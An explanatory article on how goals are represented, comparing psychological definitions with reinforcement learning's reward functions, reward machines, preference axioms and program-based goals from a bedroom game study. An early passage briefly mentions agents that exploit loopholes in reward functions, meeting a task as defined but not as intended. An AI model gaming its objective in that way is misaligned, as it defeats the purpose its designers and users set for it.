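# How agents represent their goals: accounts from cognitive science and reinforcement learning

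## What is a goal, and how does reinforcement learning describe one?

A goal representation is an internal state or structure that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Psychologists use the idea to explain why people and animals act as they do. It also matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent (anything that chooses actions, such as an animal, a person or a program) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Psychologists usually use "goal" to mean something in the mind of the creature that acts, while reinforcement learning researchers usually mean a quantity for the agent to maximise, normally chosen by someone other than the agent.

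A mouse leaves its start box, turns right at a junction and reaches a piece of cheese. Most people would say the cheese was its goal, but it is harder to say what it takes for the mouse to represent the cheese as its goal. The mouse may have had the cheese in mind from the start, or it may only tend to turn right at that junction because turning right has been rewarded before. Someone watching a single run could not tell which.

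### Four uses of one word

Some of the difficulty is verbal, since people use the word "goal" for four different things in this scene. One is the designer's objective, which is the purpose of whoever built the maze. Suppose the experimenter wants the mouse to learn the layout of the maze. The mouse doesn't know this and only receives cheese. In a computer simulation of the same maze, the programmer would replace the cheese with a number that the program receives on reaching the right square. That number is the reward signal, and an agent can obtain it without fulfilling the designer's objective. For example, a mouse that simply follows the smell of the cheese gets the cheese but may learn very little about the layout.

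Such gaps between reward and goal are common. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about them, agents often complete a task as its designer defined it but not as the designer intended, and most experienced developers now expect a reward function to contain loopholes. A gap can also be deliberate. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat choosing an agent's internal rewards as a separate optimisation problem, in which the best rewards are those that lead the agent to serve the designer's goals. These rewards may differ from the goals themselves. A simulated mouse that can plan only two steps ahead might find the cheese sooner if it also received a small reward for exploring, even though the designer does not value exploration for its own sake.

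The third use of "goal" refers to a state inside the agent. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a rat that prefers routes leading to food when hungry and routes leading to water when thirsty. The maze and the experimenter's purpose are the same in both cases, so the change must be in the rat. They add that an experimenter cannot be sure that an animal represents the task as the experimenter does, or that its preferences match the rewards on offer.

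Finally, an observer may call something a goal because it makes sense of a pattern in behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ascribe the goal of getting cheese to a mouse to the extent that they can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get cheese. Their measure does not depend on what goes on in the mouse's head. Scores range from zero for a mouse that moves at random to the maximum for one that always heads for the cheese.

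### The psychological definition

Psychologists wrote about goals for decades without settling on what the term meant. Elliot and Fryer criticized this in 2008 and drew a definition from the existing literature. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes their definition, which describes a goal as "a cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding.

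Because the definition makes a goal a cognitive representation, a creature must have something in its mind that stands for the object, which excludes a mouse with a bare tendency to turn right. The object lies in the future, so a goal concerns a possibility, and behaviour that serves it is proactive. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe this part as the imagination of future possibilities. A reflex triggered by the smell of cheese would not count. Commitment connects the representation to behaviour; Elliot and Fryer hold that the image of the future possibility causally influences what the organism does now. The phrase "approach or avoid" means the definition also covers negative goals, such as staying out of an arm of the maze where a cat once sat.

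The behaviour analysts Ramnerö and Törneke think the definition fails because it explains "goal" by means of "cognitive representation", a term with no agreed definition either. They also ask what a goal could *re-present*, since the future does not exist yet. People work towards world peace, for example, though it has never occurred. They recall B. F. Skinner's alternative, which treats talk of goals as shorthand for talk about the past. On this view, a man "looking for his glasses" is doing what has led to finding glasses before. Their own proposal is that goal-directed behaviour is behaviour under the influence of goal *statements*, spoken or silent. This fits a patient who agrees aims with a therapist. It explains much less about the mouse, which makes no statements, so only Skinner's account in terms of past rewards remains for it.

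The puzzle about the future has a reasonable reply. According to *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, a goal is the same kind of representation as a belief, but used differently. The same visual image can serve as a belief about how the world is or as a goal for how it should become. The goal and the belief must be able to match, or an agent could never recognise that it had reached its goal. If so, a goal can represent a future state that doesn't exist, just as a false belief can represent something that isn't the case.

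The commitment clause can also be disputed. The same work allows that something can be a goal before anyone pursues it, or even if nobody ever does. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Australian exercise professionals, uses a stricter definition, under which an outcome is not a person's goal until the person is willing to invest feeling, thought and behaviour in it. Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish commitment from action. *The Goal Concept* (Gollwitzer, 2018) describes the "Rubicon model", in which a person first weighs how desirable and feasible various wishes are, then makes a binding decision to pursue one, and only afterwards plans and acts. In this model, someone who has decided and is waiting for an opportunity to act already has the goal.

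The definition helps to distinguish goals from related concepts. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a desire may have no effect on behaviour, whereas a goal organises it. A habit also steers behaviour, but it can persist when the behaviour no longer makes sense. An intention specifies an end that a person means to reach, and on the stricter view it becomes a goal only if the person is willing to work for it. A subgoal is a state that, once reached, makes success at the larger goal more likely, as the junction does for the mouse.

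### The maze as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning starts with the problem an agent faces and assumes nothing about the agent's mind. The standard way to describe the problem is as a Markov decision process. Suppose the maze has five squares: the start, the junction, a left arm that is a dead end, a right arm, and the cheese square beyond the right arm. These squares are the *states*, and the moves available to the mouse in each square are the *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor some might fail. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, in this case 1 for the step onto the cheese square and 0 for every other step. The run ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state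 and action, not on how the mouse reached its current square.

The mouse's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, one needs a single score for a whole run, and this is the *discounted return*. If R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since chance may enter through the policy or the transitions, the agent maximises the average of G over everything that could happen, written E[G], the expected discounted return.

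If γ is 0.9, the direct path from the start to the junction, then to the right arm, then to the cheese takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A mouse that first wanders into the left arm and comes back takes five steps, and its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The reward function includes no reward for speed, so the shorter path is better only because of the discount factor. With γ equal to 1, the two paths would tie.

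The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Under a policy that always turns right, the start has a value of 0.81. Under a second policy, the mouse turns right with probability 0.8 whenever it is at the junction, and otherwise goes left and comes back. A right turn leads to the cheese in two steps, for a return of 0.9. A left turn brings the mouse back to the junction after two steps, for an expected return of 0.81 × V, where V is the value of the junction. So V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.86. The start is one step further back, so its value is 0.9 times this, about 0.77. This is lower than 0.81 because the mouse sometimes turns left and reaches the cheese later.

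In this description the goal is defined by the reward function, and much of the field works on the hypothesis that every goal can be expressed this way. But the reward function is part of the problem, not the agent. As Colas and colleagues note, the agent in the traditional set-up receives rewards for its steps but has no access to the function that computes them. A fully trained agent could therefore consist of a short list of moves: go forward at the start, turn right at the junction, go forward in the right arm. It would earn 0.81, the maximum for this maze, and nothing in the list would represent cheese. In reinforcement learning terms this agent pursues its goal perfectly, although it has no goal under Elliot and Fryer's definition.

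Colas and colleagues close part of this gap by building the psychological definition into the mathematics. They define a goal as a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of the cheese square, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. An agent given different coordinates has a different goal in the same maze. They reserve the word "task" for the whole decision process, including the maze.

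### Which comes first, the goal or the reward?

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) compares the vocabularies of the two fields and proposes a third. Four of its entries, paraphrased here, are relevant to the mouse.

| Term | Psychology and neuroscience | Computational reinforcement learning | Molinaro and Collins's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end state that a person or animal strives towards | The objective that the agent optimises | A representation of a future state that the agent has a motive to bring about |
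| Reward | A positive stimulus or event that makes a behaviour more likely to recur | A number that the environment returns for an action in a state | A signal of how well the agent is doing by the standard of its current goal |
| Value | The worth or importance of something | The long-term return that the agent can expect, with discounting | The agent's own estimate of the long-term benefit of a state |
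| State | The condition of a system at a particular time | The features of the environment on which the agent bases its choice | The environment, inner or outer, as the agent represents it |

For a psychologist in the first column, the cheese itself is the reward. In the second column, the reward is the number 1, and the goal is whatever maximises such numbers. Molinaro and Collins instead argue that the agent has a goal first, and that the goal determines what counts as a reward. They cite evidence that satiety dampens the brain's response to food, and experiments in which people decided faster about high-value items when they had to choose the best one, but more slowly when they had to choose the worst. If value alone drove decision speed, changing the instruction should not have reversed the effect.

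A defender of the standard picture can account for some of this by adding hunger to the state, so that the cheese gives a reward of 1 to a hungry mouse and 0 to a full one. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Molinaro and Collins discuss, similarly defines primary rewards, such as food, by how far they bring the body back towards its set points. This works well where the researcher knows beforehand which bodily quantities matter. It is less convincing for marathon runners, whose satisfaction with their finishing time depends on the time they had aimed for. One could add the target time to the state as well, but the state would then include a representation of the goal.

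The reversal makes the explanation circular if, as Molinaro and Collins also suggest, people choose goals by their expected value. Goals would then determine what is rewarding, while past rewards would determine which goals look valuable. Molinaro and Collins accept this, and suspect that the circularity is real and may help to explain habits and addiction.

### What an account of goals has to settle

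Any account of goal representation has to specify what form the goal takes. The mouse might hold a number for each square, an image of the cheese or something closer to a sentence. Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning, and observe that goals with different forms can have nearly the same meaning. The form still affects what an agent can do with the goal. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for similar behaviour, but the second is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

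An account of an agent's goal must also specify what the goal is about. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. If the maze contains only one piece of cheese, the mouse's run is compatible with all of these possibilities. Further tests can rule out some of them, but we can always add another condition to the description of the goal and ask whether it applies.

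Representing a goal can also change how an animal behaves. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the left arm and lets two trained mice see it there. A mouse that has learned only to turn right will turn right again and need fresh trials to unlearn the habit, while a mouse whose behaviour depends on a representation of the cheese can turn left on its next run. In a related test, outcome devaluation, psychologists leave the food where it is and make it unappealing.

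## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A simple reward function was enough to describe the goal in the maze. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that any goal can be described by a reward function. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines this claim.

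The hypothesis attracts researchers partly because it would reduce many problems to one. Bowling and colleagues pair it with a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal is a reward to maximise, anyone who can build a general reward maximiser can build an intelligent machine.

Rewards are also convenient to compute with, because they add up over time. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In the maze, an algorithm can start next to the cheese and work backwards one square at a time, multiplying by the discount factor at each step, without comparing whole routes. This method, *dynamic programming*, relies on a Markov reward, which doesn't depend on earlier history. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three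 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that with such a reward, there is always a best policy that takes a fixed action in each state.

### What a reward means

A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward in the maze, for example, changes every value but not the ranking of the mouse's policies. Abel and Ho borrow a distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. In their terms, rewards are part of the *syntax* of a goal, along with the rules for combining them into an expected discounted return. The *semantics* is the resulting set of preferences over policies, so two reward functions that rank all policies alike have the same meaning.

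The distinction matters when goals combine. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a large cheese straight ahead and two small cheeses, one blue and one pink, on either side of the direct path. The rat's best path bends towards the blue cheese if it wants the large and blue ones, and towards the pink cheese if it wants the large and pink ones. Averaging the two paths gives a straight line to the large cheese, which misses both small ones. A rat that combined the two goals before planning would collect all three. So a theory of how goals combine has to describe operations on the goals themselves, because applying the same operations to behaviour can turn two sensible plans into a poor one.

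### A goal that no Markov reward fits

Testing the reward hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that doesn't depend on reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that a learner, Bob, will carry it out. In the simplest version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value at the start than every other policy. Alice could also rank the policies in more detail, or rank the paths that Bob might take. For each of these three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

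Abel and Ho later restated the result as if it held in every finite environment, which overstates it. In an environment with one state and two actions, the only possible sets of acceptable policies are either action alone or both, and a reward function can express each of these by favouring one action or treating both alike.

Two states are enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, changing rooms at every step whatever it does. In each room it presses either a left lever or a right lever. Write LR for the policy of pressing left in the first room and right in the second, and so on. The goal is to take the same action in both rooms, so LL and RR are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this goal, in which the agent must act differently in the two states.)

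Let r₁(a) be the reward for action a in the first room and r₂(b) the reward for action b in the second. An agent that starts in the first room collects r₁(a) at the first, third and fifth steps and r₂(b) at the steps between, so the value of its policy is a sum of two separate parts:

V(ab) = f(a) + g(b), where f(a) = r₁(a)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) and g(b) = r₂(b)(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …)

LL must beat LR, so f(L) + g(L) > f(L) + g(R), which means g(L) > g(R). But RR must also beat RL, so f(R) + g(R) > f(R) + g(L), which means g(R) > g(L). No reward function can satisfy both conditions, and changing the discount factor does not help. The reward in the second room has to favour the same lever whatever the agent did in the first room, but under this goal the better lever depends on that first choice.

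The obstacle disappears if the state also records the agent's last action. The reward can then be 1 whenever the current action matches the last one, and 0 otherwise. LL and RR earn 1 at every step after the first, for a return of γ/(1 − γ), while LR and RL earn nothing.

Goals that no reward function can express are common. On a grid, "always move in the same direction" is one of them for a similar reason, since moving north everywhere and moving east everywhere are both acceptable, but mixtures of them are not. Abel and colleagues also generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

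The check for each set relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that reflect how often and how soon the policy leads to each state and action. If the rewards are treated as unknowns, the requirement that every acceptable policy beat every other policy becomes a list of linear inequalities. Standard methods can quickly find rewards that satisfy the list or establish that none exist. The list can be fairly short, because it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state.

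How serious the result is depends on what it takes to express a goal. If a goal is just one policy with a fixed action in each state, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal, by giving a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with it. Skalse and Abate think this requirement is too weak. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Bowling and colleagues worry instead that identifying goals with policies leaves the agent little to work out, since an agent that already has the policy only needs to follow it.

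### The axioms behind a reward function

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles that yield various histories with given probabilities. The environment limits which histories the agent can bring about but doesn't affect these preferences. They prove that a Markov reward function can express the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. There is also a version of the proof that a computer can check.

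| Axiom | What it requires | What giving it up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Values with no common measure, such as justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Circular preferences, which may leave no best option |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better | Limits on averages, and some kinds of caution about risk |
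| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priorities, in which no amount of one good makes up for another |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Placing the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Goals for which the past changes what is desirable next |

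The axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that better gambles have higher average utility. If the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

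Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. Let t be a single step, and write t·A for the gamble A with t placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If u(t) is the reward for step t, the value of a run is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, which is the rule dynamic programming uses. The discount factor γ(t) may vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the more common case of a fixed discount.

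The axiom can also be stated without numbers. When γ(t) is 1, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One toss gives either A after a delay of t or B at once, and the other gives either B after a delay of t or A at once. The agent goes through t with the same probability in both, and under the axiom it must not care whether t delays A or B.

The two-room goal breaks this axiom. In the second room, the agent should prefer whichever of left or right it pressed in the first, so changing the first press reverses its preference. Since γ(t) is never negative, placing a step in front of two histories can shrink or remove the preference between them, but cannot reverse it.

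Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. A reward function assigns each a number, which settles the comparison even if the designer had no view about it. Treating the designer as indifferent would also be inaccurate, because someone who is indifferent between two options should accept a small payment to pick one, whereas someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to decide when offered the payment.

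Some goals that sound ordinary violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible, provided that its taxis are on time on average. Trip A earns £10 and arrives on time. Trip B earns £30 but arrives ten minutes late, so the firm prefers A. Trip C earns nothing and arrives ten minutes early. If a coin toss replaces half of the trips with C, the firm's preference reverses, because B and C together average £15 and are on time, while A and C average £5 and are five minutes early. Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal for *constrained* problems, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

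They also argue that such goals are flawed. Suppose the coin has landed and ruled out C. Before the toss, the firm planned to make trip B in this case, but now it prefers A. What it should do next therefore depends on a trip that did not happen. This is a good objection to a firm that cares about each trip separately. It is weaker against a regulator who limits average lateness across a fleet, because the early trips do take place in other taxis.

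### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

Some changes to a reward function leave its meaning intact, and one of them is useful in training. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Abel and Ho compare this to a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If the runner gets a point for each minute faster than the day before, then improving by five minutes, losing them the next day and regaining them the day after earns ten points for five minutes of progress. The runner could repeat this cycle and collect points forever without getting closer to the original goal.

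The solution is to take points away for lost minutes. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues that gives the general form, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how fit the runner is. For each step from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

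[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starts in the same state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Bonuses of any other form may change which behaviour is best. Abel and Ho compare shaping to rephrasing a sentence, which changes its syntax but not its semantics.

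### Other languages for goals

Shaping cannot help if no Markov reward expresses the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, a delivery that someone requested earlier looks the same as one that nobody requested.

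A designer can write a goal such as "no coffee until someone asks for it" as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formula is true or false of a whole run, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true.

A *reward machine* describes the same goal using a finite number of internal states. The coffee task needs two: "request open" and "no request open". The machine switches between them when someone asks for coffee or receives it, and it rewards only deliveries made while a request is open. As *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) points out, the states of the environment and the machine together contain all the information that the reward depends on, so the usual algorithms work again on the combined state. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a machine with a single state can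 produce any Markov reward. Machines with more states can distinguish histories by any pattern that takes a fixed amount of memory to recognise, but they cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. The designer does not always have to build the machine by hand, since *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) presents a method that learns one from the rewards an agent has received.

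No single practical language can express every goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing goals by the rankings of policies each one can produce. Temporal logic, reward machines and *average reward*, which scores a policy by its long-run reward per step, can each produce rankings that the other two cannot.

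Small examples show why. When nothing is random, a temporal logic formula is either true or false for each policy, so it cannot put three policies in strict order. But temporal logic can distinguish some policies more sharply than a reward machine can. If the goal is "eventually press the button", an agent that presses with a probability of one in a million at each step is certain to succeed in the long run, while an agent that never presses is certain to fail. With a reward machine, such a small change in the policy can change the score only slightly. Average reward is unaffected by a mistake that the agent makes only once, early on.

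*Boolean composition* mainly makes goals easier to write down. Abel and Ho describe work by Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who showed that under modest assumptions a designer can join ordinary reward-based tasks with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a designer could combine "reach a square with cheese" and "reach a square on the left" to form "reach a square with cheese that is not on the left". Each of these tasks might have a suitable Markov reward of its own, but with composition nobody has to design it from scratch. Programs that compute rewards, discussed in the next section, offer more ways to combine goals.

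*Lexicographic* goals rank one aim strictly above another. A taxi firm might put safety first and let earnings decide only between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal involves several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in earnings can make up for a small loss of safety, which the firm wanted to rule out. The same theorem excludes the goal of maximizing the lowest reward, except in trivial cases. A firm choosing among finitely many policies could give safety such a large weight that earnings never outweigh it. This fails if the firm can vary its policies continuously, because differences in safety can then be arbitrarily small.

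Subramani and colleagues note that some lexicographic rankings do not correspond to any numerical score, whether or not it is based on rewards. Suppose a ranking compares policies by safety first and then by earnings, and each can take any value between 0 and 1. For every level of safety, the scores of policies with different earnings would span an interval, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction, so every level of safety would have a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

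Risk aversion causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists usually explain this by applying a curved utility function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have this effect across all possible runs. A new reward function that ranks all runs as the old one did can only stretch their returns or shift them by a constant. The value of the next unit depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that amount unless the state includes it.

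### Is every goal a preference?

If reward is too narrow, preference may be a better candidate for what all goals have in common. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will amount to a preference relation. Such a relation can express lexicographic goals, since a ranking does not have to correspond to a numerical score. It can also accommodate incomparable values if it can leave some pairs unranked.

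Goals about what an agent *could* do are harder to express. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose two mice walk to the cheese by the same route and never turn back, but a door silently locks behind one of them. The mice have had the same experiences, but only the one that can still return has met the goal. A preference over experiences therefore cannot rank one mouse above the other, so we would have to rank combinations of a policy and an environment. Rewards have a related limitation. If the designer knows the maze, a reward function can penalise every square from which there is no way back, but Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward function expresses a goal of this kind in every environment.

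The conjecture holds if we can choose freely what the preferences rank, but it then becomes less informative. One of the 17 languages Subramani and colleagues compare is a ranking of policies, which by definition can express every objective in their framework. If the mouse can try four directions in each of the four squares where it has to move, it has 4⁴ = 256 policies with a fixed move in each square. A ranking of these policies would capture what many goals imply for the maze, but it is an implausible account of what the mouse has in its head.

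A preference also lacks the commitment that psychologists include in their definition of a goal. For decades, someone may prefer being fit to being unfit without ever making fitness a goal. So a preference relation may well describe what a goal *means*, in Abel and Ho's sense, without explaining what it is to have one. In their earlier paper with Harutyunyan, they more cautiously called preferences "just another language for characterizing goals" and expected that there are others.

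### Can a richer state rescue reward?

Defenders of scalar reward generally reply that these counterexamples leave something out of the state. Including the last action solved the two-room problem, and including open requests solves the coffee problem. An agent that knows its total reward so far can also pursue some goals about risk, such as keeping the total within a given range, an example from Abel and Ho. At the limit, the state contains the whole history, and a theorem shows that a suitable reward then always exists if the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

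In the limit, however, the state contains the whole history and never occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn what to do in it by returning to it. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues confined their study to Markov rewards. The reply is therefore most useful when a small addition to the state is enough, as with a reward machine.

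A richer state cannot restore independence either. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus λ times the total's variance, where λ sets how much it dislikes uncertainty. If λ is greater than 2, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the first reward cannot guarantee that total. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the missing information to the state.

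That makes the best plan available but does not reproduce the whole ranking. When λ is exactly 2, choosing the opposite scores 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it also scores 1. If the agent tosses a coin to decide between these two plans, its total is 1 with probability ¾ and 2 with probability ¼. The average is then 1.25 and the variance 0.1875, so the score is 0.875. With any reward function, however the state is defined, the value of a coin toss between two plans is the average of their values, so it can never be worse than both. A defender of the reward hypothesis has to say that a goal like this is irrational, as Bowling and colleagues say of goals that break independence. Yet in the *Allais paradox*, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, people often give up some expected winnings for certainty in a way that breaks independence. Bowling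 and colleagues reply that people who behave irrationally may still have rational goals that they pursue badly.

When a richer state does make it possible to write a goal as a reward, the state specifies part of the goal. In the two-room problem, the reward of 1 for a match could not be defined without the record of the last action. Reward machines likewise differ largely in their internal states, which track the agent's progress on its task. The marathon runner's target time also became part of the goal's specification when it was added to the state. The agent still maximises a single number, but we need to look at both its rewards and what its state tracks to know what it is trying to achieve.

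## What form do the goals that people invent take?

Most of the goals discussed so far came from a designer, but people also invent their own, often for fun and with no obvious use. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park, and a child who wanted to build a "truck carrier truck". They propose that such a goal is a program that scores a record of someone's behaviour by how well it met the goal. In the car park example, a space counts only if the man has not parked there before, so the program has to keep a list of the spaces he has used.

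### What a representation of goals should offer

In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) doubt that a reward function is a good way to write every goal, whether a person is giving a goal to a machine or an autotelic agent is setting its own. They ask instead what features a representation of goals should have, and they list four in their talk slides, *Goals in RL*. *Abstraction* lets a goal refer to any ball instead of a particular one, or to something as broad as acting safely. *Temporal extension* lets a goal cover a sequence of events. *Compositionality* lets people build new goals from parts of old ones. *Grounding* connects a goal to what the agent can observe, and without it the agent could not judge its progress.

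The usual formats for representing goals each have trouble with abstraction, combination or grounding. An agent can compare a picture of the finished scene with what its camera shows, but no single picture means "some ball in some bin". Reward functions combine as numbers, but goals often don't. Adding a reward for hitting the wall to a reward for landing in the bin doesn't express the goal of bouncing the ball off the wall into the bin, because a player could collect both rewards with separate throws. Language handles abstraction and combination easily but is hard to ground in what the agent perceives. Programs are designed to be combined and can express any abstraction in their vocabulary, though Davidson and Gureckis leave open how well a program could express a goal as abstract as "act safely".

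### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

To find out what goals people invent, Davidson and colleagues built a three-dimensional simulation of a child's bedroom, full of balls, blocks and furniture. Their work on this question began with *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (2022). Online participants explored the room and invented a one-player game using only what they could see. They described in ordinary English how to play, how to score and, if necessary, how to prepare the room. They could try the game and revise it. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, which left 98.

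They translated each game by hand into a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language made for one subject. They started with a standard language for planning problems and extended it when a game contained something it could not express. Every program has a scoring rule and one or more "preferences", which here are patterns of events to look for in the player's behaviour, not rankings of outcomes. A program can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

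Davidson and colleagues used the programs to count the games' building blocks, and found 126 different ones when they ignored which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. Participants' choice of objects followed physical common sense. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. One participant who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land *on* the bin, because it would not fit inside.

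### A throwing game, line by line

One of the patterns is a throw from the rug into a bin. The preprint, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, gives it in the researchers' own notation. In plainer words, and with the simplest possible scoring rule added as line 5, it looks like this:

```
1  Find a ball B and a bin H for which these happen in order:
2     at one moment, the player is on the rug and holds B
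3     at every moment after that, B is moving and the player does not hold it
4     until a moment when B is still and inside H
5  Score 1 point each time this happens
```

Line 1 makes the goal abstract by allowing any ball and any bin. Line 2 fixes where the throw starts. Line 3 describes the flight, and line 4 describes the landing. If the ball hits the rim and comes to rest on the floor, line 4 is not satisfied and the player gets nothing. A player who walks to the bin and puts the ball in also gets nothing, because the player is still holding the ball after leaving the rug, which violates line 3. The walk and the throw both end with a ball in the bin, so a reward based only on where things are at the end would be the same for both. The researchers' software turns the program into a reward machine to score a record of play.

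The program has no term for throwing and checks only that the ball is moving and that nobody is holding it. If the bin stood beside the rug, a player could score by dropping the ball straight in. Most people would probably say the inventor didn't mean for that to count.

Davidson and colleagues checked their translations against recordings of the participants' own play. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program, and 56 satisfied every part. This is a fairly weak check, since someone who threw balls around at random would satisfy parts of many programs. But a participant who missed a part may have failed at a hard game or not bothered to play it, since nobody paid them to succeed.

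### Generating new games

If programs capture what people's goals are like, it should be possible to generate new programs that people find natural. Davidson and colleagues' generator uses a function to score how human-like a game is and searches for games that score well.

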